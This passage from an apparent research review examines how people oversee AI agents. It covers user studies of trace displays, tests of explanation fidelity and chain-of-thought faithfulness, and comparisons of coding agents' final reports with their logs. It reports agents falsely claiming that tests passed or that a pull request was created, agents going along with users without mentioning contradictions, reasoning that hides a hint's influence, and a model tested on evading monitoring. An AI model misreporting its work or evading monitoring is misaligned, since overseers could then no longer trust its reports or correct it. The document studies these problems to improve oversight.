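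Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, reviewed three finished tasks with each display. The agent's answer was wrong in two of the three. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Flowchart | Text with citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
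| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Mean time per task | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

People did best with the list of requirements and assumptions for both right and wrong answers, so it did not simply make them more suspicious. They also took about a third longer with it. However, each display had its own three tasks, so the results could look like this even if all three displays were equally good, for example if the errors in the flowchart tasks happened to be harder to spot. The scoring also involved some judgement. During the study, the researchers realised that "impossible to confirm" was a reasonable response to some tasks, and one of them decided before the analysis which tasks these were.

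Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed logical or that they would have done the same. For the aquarium, a sensible process is to find the prices of the annual passes and the daily tickets, multiply the ticket price by four and subtract the price of the passes. A flowchart of these steps looks right even if the agent guessed one of the prices. People who approve the steps because the plan is sensible can therefore miss errors in how the agent carried it out.

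Evidence on the screen could mislead people checking an agent's work. One person accepted a wrong answer because every criterion they could think of had supporting evidence. When several screenshots supported the same claim, some people did not look at every one.

But participants needed to see the agent's process. One caught an error by noticing that the agent, which was supposed to find reviews by parents, had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. Participants opened the full trace to understand what the agent had done eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the text. They ranked the original interface last for overall preference, but first for checking an answer because it contained the most detail.

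### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study tested an interface that combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took people to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original one. Half the answers were wrong, and people had about five minutes to judge each one. This time, the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces.

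They report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread between individual values:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages for the new and old interfaces, s is the standard deviation for the two combined, and J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

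When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Dividing the unrounded difference of −41.2 seconds by the standard deviation of about 61.7 gives a standardised difference of −0.67, or −0.65 after correction. The saving would be useful if real, but the 95% confidence interval extends past zero to 0.12, so chance could explain the difference. Across all answers, people saved only about 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

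Accuracy rose from 73% with the old interface (35 of 48 judgements correct) to 77% with the new one (37 of 48), an effect size of g = 0.18. The published averages imply that people accepted 22 of the 24 right answers with the old interface and all 24 with the new one, and caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The new interface therefore did not help this group catch more errors, although the study was too small to rule out a considerable benefit.

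Participants also rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7:

| Judgement | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

Confidence changed most when people missed an error (g = 0.85). With the old interface, they were on average 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than a right one. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both. This could be harmful even if people catch the same number of errors, because someone who doubts an answer can check it again or ask a colleague. The averages for missed errors rest on only 11 judgements per interface, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

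Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received one. In the invoice example, "follows the company's rules for due dates" would get a green tick if the agent said it had followed them, whether or not it had. Users could mistake the tick for the result of an independent check.

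People also tended to check the parts easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many used the browser to do the task themselves, which could have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several said they would not put in so much effort in everyday life, so the comparison might give different results at work.

### Defects that pass the available checks

All 36 people in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues used the same interface, with a task description, a code editor, a panel for running code and a chat with the coding agent. The study did not test a visualisation or any other aid to oversight, but it shows at which point people's checking fails, and therefore where a display might help.

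Each participant completed six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code had a defect that made the provided checks fail. In the remaining two, its code had a silent defect, which those checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

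One task was to calculate a member's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. People could also find the defect by reading the code.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in every task. The 43 failures divide as follows:

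| Where the checking failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the provided checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as running the example again | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In the first three rows, which account for 34 of the failures, people never produced evidence of the defect, so a clearer display of their test results would not have revealed it. Such a display might have helped in the five tasks where people had the evidence but misread it. Showing which requirements no test had covered could have helped in many more tasks by suggesting what to test next. Dissanayake and colleagues propose highlighting untested requirements, but they have not tried it.

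People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time went into making the repair, so the difference does not prove that people find more defects when they check for longer. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

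Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though practice may explain some of this gain. The proportion who made additional checks stayed at about 92%, but more of those checks addressed the task's requirements, and people interpreted the results better. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so people improved without becoming better at judging when they had succeeded.

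A visible failure may also make people more alert for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, people would have little reason to stay alert with a reliable agent, just as the operators in the previous studies had little reason to with reliable automation.

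The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate and keyboard activity. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished successful tasks from failed ones. However, people spent 62% of the time not typing in tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking, so an employer who measured oversight by typing could mistake careful people for idle ones.

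### How people oversee agents at work

Experiments require participants to examine an agent's output, but people who use agents in their jobs may hardly look at it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, summarise interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu with seventeen developers, who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. In another study they cite, four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of their assistant's output.

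Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also mention a comparison of strategies for overseeing agents that operate a computer. The strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they could correct them. This is a reason to measure the two separately, because users could encounter fewer problems without getting better at correcting them.

The other interviews had similar findings. VibeTrace's designers interviewed 12 people, most of whom reviewed an agent's work only after it had finished, though some monitored the intermediate steps of ambiguous or risky tasks. They valued information about what the agent had done, but doubted the summaries it wrote. They had some reason for doubt, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that such summaries refer to only about one in eleven of the agent's actions.

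Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who checked its work less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the agent had done well before. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only afterwards that they had been checking less, including one who became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Several described long conversations in which they approved commands or asked for another correction without thinking about the content. A long record of human approvals is therefore poor evidence that anyone evaluated the work.

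When people have a picture of the trace, they may use it mainly to look things up. The eight experienced users of VibeTrace usually began with the conversation, then went to the picture to find a particular step. Six of them kept the cursor over the picture most of the time, while the other two kept it over the conversation more than half the time. Cursor position only roughly indicates where someone is looking, but it suggests that some users would rarely consult even a good picture.

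### Why both kinds of result can be true

The favourable and unfavourable results do not contradict each other, because the studies gave people different tasks, used different comparisons and measured different outcomes.

| Study | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Watching to Steering* (20 people) | A coding agent's native log | Find and explain events | Faster and more accurate |
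| Zhao and colleagues (8 people) | The agent's standard dashboard | Find and explain events | Faster and more accurate |
| *Atlas* (14 people) | A chat with the agent's outputs | Make sense of research runs | Better ratings and lower workload |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study (12 people) | An interface with summaries and linked screenshots | Decide whether an answer is right | Possibly faster at finding errors, no clear gain in accuracy, more confidence in wrong judgements |

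The trace records facts such as which command failed, and a picture that makes the failed command easy to find will help people identify it. But the trace may not contain the correct price of a child's ticket, or may contain only the agent's guess. Someone checking the answer then has to realise that the price needs checking and look it up elsewhere.

It was also harder to show an improvement in some studies than in others. A native log in a terminal leaves a lot of room for improvement. The old interface in the third study already had summaries, screenshots and links between the two, and participants could also consult the web, so a new display had to be much better to make a visible difference.

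A large improvement in finding the step where an agent went wrong can lead to only a small improvement in catching errors. As an invented example, suppose that 76% of people find the step and 60% of those realise that it is wrong. They then catch 0.76 × 0.60 = 46% of the errors. If a better display raises the first figure to 95% and the second stays at 60%, people catch 57%. With 24 wrong answers per interface, as in the third study, that is fewer than three additional errors caught. A study would need about 300 wrong answers per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, even if every judgement were independent.

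By this standard, most of the samples are far too small to show whether a display improves error detection. VibeTrace and AgentGUI had enough participants to detect big differences in speed and accuracy on their own questions. But VibeTrace used only ten excerpts, and Zhao and colleagues used four runs, so recruiting more participants would not show whether the results apply to other traces. The four runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes, while some people interviewed for Atlas had agents that worked for more than 19 hours.

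Another weakness is that the designers wrote the questions in both studies. As with the tasks for Graphectory Viewer, some questions may suit the new display. For example, a question about where an error occurred is easier to answer with a picture that shows failed actions in red. As a precaution, Zhao and colleagues made sure that both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, and told participants where to find it. But after the study they had to discard one question that had no correct answer and accept additional answers to two others.

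Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took their tasks from an existing set of tests for web agents and used the agent's real mistakes. This gave them less opportunity to favour their own interface, so its failure to improve accuracy is more credible. However, they wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, which probably helped the interface. A program that produced them automatically would probably make additional mistakes, and people would then have to check the display as well as the agent.

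## Computational tests of whether a display is faithful to the agent

A display can show its data clearly and still mislead an overseer, as with the green ticks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based on the agent's own account. A display has poor fidelity if its data do not match what produced the agent's behaviour. Researchers can test parts of this fidelity without human participants, by comparing the data with another record or by rerunning the agent in a changed situation.

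### Four sources of data

What an overseer can conclude from a display depends on where its data came from.

| Source | Example | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged actions | The commands a coding agent ran | What the agent did, and in what order | Why it did so, or whether the result is right |
| Internal values | A robot's Q-values, or activity inside a neural network | What the agent calculated | What a value means in human terms or, without a further test, whether it changed the action |
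| A simpler model fitted to the agent | PolicyExplainer's decision tree | Which action the agent picks, wherever the two agree | How the agent arrived at that action |
| The agent's own account | A plan, written reasoning or a final report | What the agent wrote, which may point to an error | That the account is true or complete |

A coding agent's trace usually mixes commands logged by the program that runs the agent with the agent's own comments on its work. If a designer draws both as the same kind of node, an overseer may give them equal weight. Logged actions are also limited evidence, since a log can establish that an agent clicked "add to basket" but not that the item is in the basket.

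### When 99% agreement is not enough

For a fitted model, the usual measure of fidelity is the share of states in which it picks the agent's action:

F = (states where the model picks the agent's action) ÷ (states tested)

The decision tree that Mishra and colleagues fitted to the taxi's policy had a fidelity of at least 99%, but a tree with fidelity this high can still hide a serious fault. In an invented example, a warehouse robot has 10,000 states, and in 150 of them a person is standing in its path. It should stop in all 150, but because of a fault in its training it drives on in 100. A small decision tree fitted to the robot has the rule "if a person is in the path, stop" and matches the robot everywhere else. The tree differs from the robot only in those 100 states, so its fidelity is 99%, yet an overseer who reads it will wrongly conclude that the robot always stops for people.

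The tree matches the robot in only 33% of the 150 states with a person. If the 100 mismatches were scattered evenly over all the states, the overall figure would still be 99%, but only one or two of the mismatches would involve a person. Testing the tree on recorded runs could give an even higher overall figure. If a person is in the way in one step out of 1,000, and these steps are spread evenly over the 150 states, the tree matches the robot in 99.93% of steps.

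A high score can also mean that the agent's behaviour was too uniform for a meaningful test. *ReShap* (2026) measures the fidelity of decision trees and two kinds of regression fitted to game-playing agents. For two Atari games, it leaves out one result because the agent's recorded play contained only one distinct action. A model that always predicted that action would have scored 100%.

One remedy is to report fidelity separately for the states that matter most. Someone who knows the warehouse has to list these states, because scores based on the robot's own Q-values can miss dangers the robot has not learned about.

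Agreement in single states does not guarantee similar behaviour over time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a decision tree that imitates a neural network balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the same recorded states, the tree's forces closely follow the network's. Over a whole run, though, the network adjusts the force smoothly while the tree switches rapidly between fixed levels. Even rare mismatches add up over a run. If they occurred independently in 1% of steps, the tree would match every action in only about 37% of 100-step runs (0.99¹⁰⁰).

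### Changing the game to test a saliency map

Researchers can test a claim about why an agent acts by changing the supposed cause and seeing what happens. Atrey and colleagues did this for claims based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. They first collected 46 such claims from 11 papers by other researchers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

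Atrey and colleagues then used versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score. Programs that make saliency maps usually blur or cover some pixels instead, which can produce a screen that never occurs in the game and that the agent never learned to handle.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The map was bright around a tunnel through the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the brightness should have followed the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew when they moved them right.

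In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pacman, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent might be using the score as a guide. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways. The agent played worse, often because it died early, but the brightness of the score followed nearly the same pattern as before. The agent did depend on the score in some way, but the map gave little indication of which changes would harm its play.

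The map for Amidar also seemed to brighten enemies when they came close. In 1,000 recorded frames, the relation between brightness and distance was weak, and its direction varied between enemies. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

These experiments cast more doubt on the explanations people drew from the maps than on the maps themselves. The Breakout agent may have relied on a tunnel on one side of the screen and ignored the same tunnel elsewhere. In that case, the map would be accurate but the general claim about tunnels would be wrong. The experiments also covered only two games and one training method. Still, a designer who captions a map "aiming for the tunnel" is making a claim that needs to be tested separately.

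Later researchers tested the maps more directly by replacing the learned numbers in the agent's neural network with random ones. If a map reflects what the agent has learned, this should change it. Huber and colleagues ran this check on the maps from their Pacman study, working backwards from the network's last layer. The maps depended on the learned numbers, but not enough on those in the final layers, which turn what the network has detected into a value for each action. A map could therefore look much the same whichever action it explained. This may be one reason the maps helped people so little in that study.

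Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five kinds of map on four games. They used the same check and also degraded the image to see whether the areas a map marked as important affected the agent. Such checks can only rule out bad maps, because nobody knows the network's true reasons. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) offers a possible solution, a simulated Atari console that researchers understand completely and can use as a test case with correct answers. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have used saliency maps for learning agents mainly as an exploratory tool, as Atrey and colleagues recommended.

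### Changing the prompt of a language model

With a language model, researchers can edit the prompt instead of the game. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated why a model misdescribed a short function that generates random numbers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and the model wrongly took them for the limits of the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the inputs were named "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the names caused the error.

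Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether data from inside a model help predict the effect of such edits. A second language model read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools that describe the first model's internal activity in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions almost always covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For one tool, they included a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

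The same kinds of tools have helped in tests where researchers had trained a model to hide a particular behaviour. But a panel that lists "maximum" and "minimum" among a model's active concepts does not show that these concepts caused the model's mistake.

### Agents' plans and final reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' plans and final reports with the agents' logs. The data covered 355,942 logged actions from 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded while working on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions came from one product, Claude Code. The researchers used a language model to extract the planned steps and the reports' claims from the agents' text, then sorted the steps, claims and actions into six types, such as reading, writing and executing.

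On average, the reports did not mention 90.6% of the logged actions, largely because they were short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made only four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a claim such as "I updated all twelve files" would count as one action. Even a perfectly accurate report of this size would therefore leave out 55 of the 59 actions, or 93%.

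In a second test, the language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone. It scored 0.20 on average on a measure called F1, which falls when the model misses actions or invents them:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (reconstructed + logged)

A model that correctly reconstructed four of 59 actions and invented none would score 8 ÷ 63 = 0.13. The low average therefore mainly shows that the reports are short, which is what many readers want. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tests for omissions more directly. It checks which questions about the state of a task someone could answer from the report and which they could answer from the execution record.

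Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's comparison with the agents' plans is more informative. They measure how far an agent departed from its plan as

D = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

P is the planned sequence of action types, |P| is its length and L is the log. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both P and L in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the invoice agent plans to read the rules, write the repair and execute the tests, but stops after the repair. Two of its three planned steps are in the log, so D is 1/3. D averaged 0.36 across the 2,646 sessions with a plan, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change the code later when an agent had departed further from its plan, so these departures were not a sign of bad work.

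If the invoice agent reports that it read the rules, repaired the function and ran the tests, its report matches the whole plan, but only two-thirds of the report matches the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich subtract the log match from the plan match, which gives 0.33. The median difference was zero, so the reports did not generally resemble the plans more than the work. However, the difference tended to grow as agents departed further from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55), which is when an overseer would most need an accurate report of the work.

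Some of this correlation could be an artefact. Both measures use the same plan and log, so a mistake in extracting or classifying a step could raise both. In a manual check, about 19% of the planned steps that the language model extracted were not in the agent's text. The six types are also coarse, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would count as having followed its plan.

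Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how often the reports contained false claims. They used a language model to judge whether the logs supported the claims, but its judgements matched a human coder's on only 56% of a sample of 99, so they drew no conclusions from them. The coder did find some clearly false claims. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but its log contained no such action.

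*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested coding agents for false reports under controlled conditions. The agents received small projects, each with a shortcut that only made the job look finished. Of the 14 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, most never presented the shortcut as a finished job in 12 runs. The combinations differed much more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Some mentioned the contradiction whenever they went along with the user, while others went along without mentioning it in all six replies. One model went along silently in three of six replies in one program and in all six in another, so a result for a model may not apply to every product that uses it.

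*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete its task and still misdescribe what it observed, what a file contains or how something works. An overseer who has checked a function the agent repaired therefore still has to check the agent's explanation before passing it on to a colleague.

### Written reasoning and planted hints

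Many language models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and a display may present this text as the reason for an action. To test whether the text reveals what influenced an answer, researchers add a hint to the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thought that answer was correct. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it.

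Models switched answers in 10,276 cases. One language-model judge found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. A combination of keyword search and three other judges put the figure at 82.6%. The gap was widest when the hint was a professor's opinion, at 54% for the single judge and 97% for the combination. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while the single judge was asked to assess whether the answer depended on the hint. Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an acknowledgement.

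How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. According to the single judge, they acknowledged 79% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of hints claiming that the model had given the same answer before.

In an approximate keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, found that in 55.4% of cases where the hint influenced the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. People whose interface shows only the final answer would not see these mentions of the hint.

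Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text must omit some of what influenced an answer. They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings, this changed the model's answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

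Zaman and Srivastava also gave models the same question many times. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hints were data tags or black squares. They therefore do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

An overseer usually sees only one attempt. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it 89% of the time, but someone reading a single trace would find no mention of it 87% of the time.

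Reading a model's reasoning more closely may not reveal a hint's influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts models at different points in their reasoning to find where a hint takes effect. The hint may slightly bias many sentences, in which case no single sentence would look wrong to an overseer.

Explanations can also become more convincing and less faithful at the same time. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a decision by editing the text to try to change it. One prompting method produced smaller edits that were closer to the reasons people gave, but less likely to change the decision.

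OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the written reasoning of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that auditors need methods beyond reading it. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show how often the model does so in ordinary use.

### Using an incomplete record

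An incomplete account can still expose errors. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can be informative for monitoring even if it does not mirror the model's computation. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 10 of 100 runs, and its reasoning mentions the shortcut in 7 of them. If an overseer rejects those 7 runs, 3 of the remaining 93 contain a shortcut, so the share of bad runs falls from 10% to about 3%. If the reasoning mentioned only 4 of the 10 shortcuts, the share would still fall to about 6%. However, the overseer might mistake reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut for proof that the run is clean.

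An agent's account is more useful when a program can check it against the agent's logged actions. If the agent reports that the tests pass, the program can search the log for a command that ran them after the last edit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims about results when the log contains no action that could have verified them, and showing which planned steps have a matching action. Such a display would have exposed the agent that only searched the test files, but it would not reveal an error that the tests miss.

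### What only human participants can show

A display can pass all these tests without helping anyone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model in place of a human reader. A developer who knows the project might infer much more from the same four claims, or might not read them at all. Karvonen and colleagues also used language models to make the predictions, so people might gain more or less from the same tools.

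*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict how a model would answer altered questions. The size of the benefit depended on who made the predictions and how the researchers had altered the questions. People also became more confident. The explanations helped despite doubts about whether they were faithful, so a fidelity score cannot replace a test of usefulness.

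The two goals can also conflict. A decision tree that matches the robot in every state may have too many branches for anyone to follow, while a smaller tree with some mismatches may give people a better idea of what the robot will usually do. Only an experiment with people could show how many mismatches are acceptable, or whether overseers would heed a note that the tree matches the robot in only 33% of states with a person in the robot's path. Researchers could show two groups the small tree, include the note for only one group, and count how many people in each would let the robot into a busy aisle.
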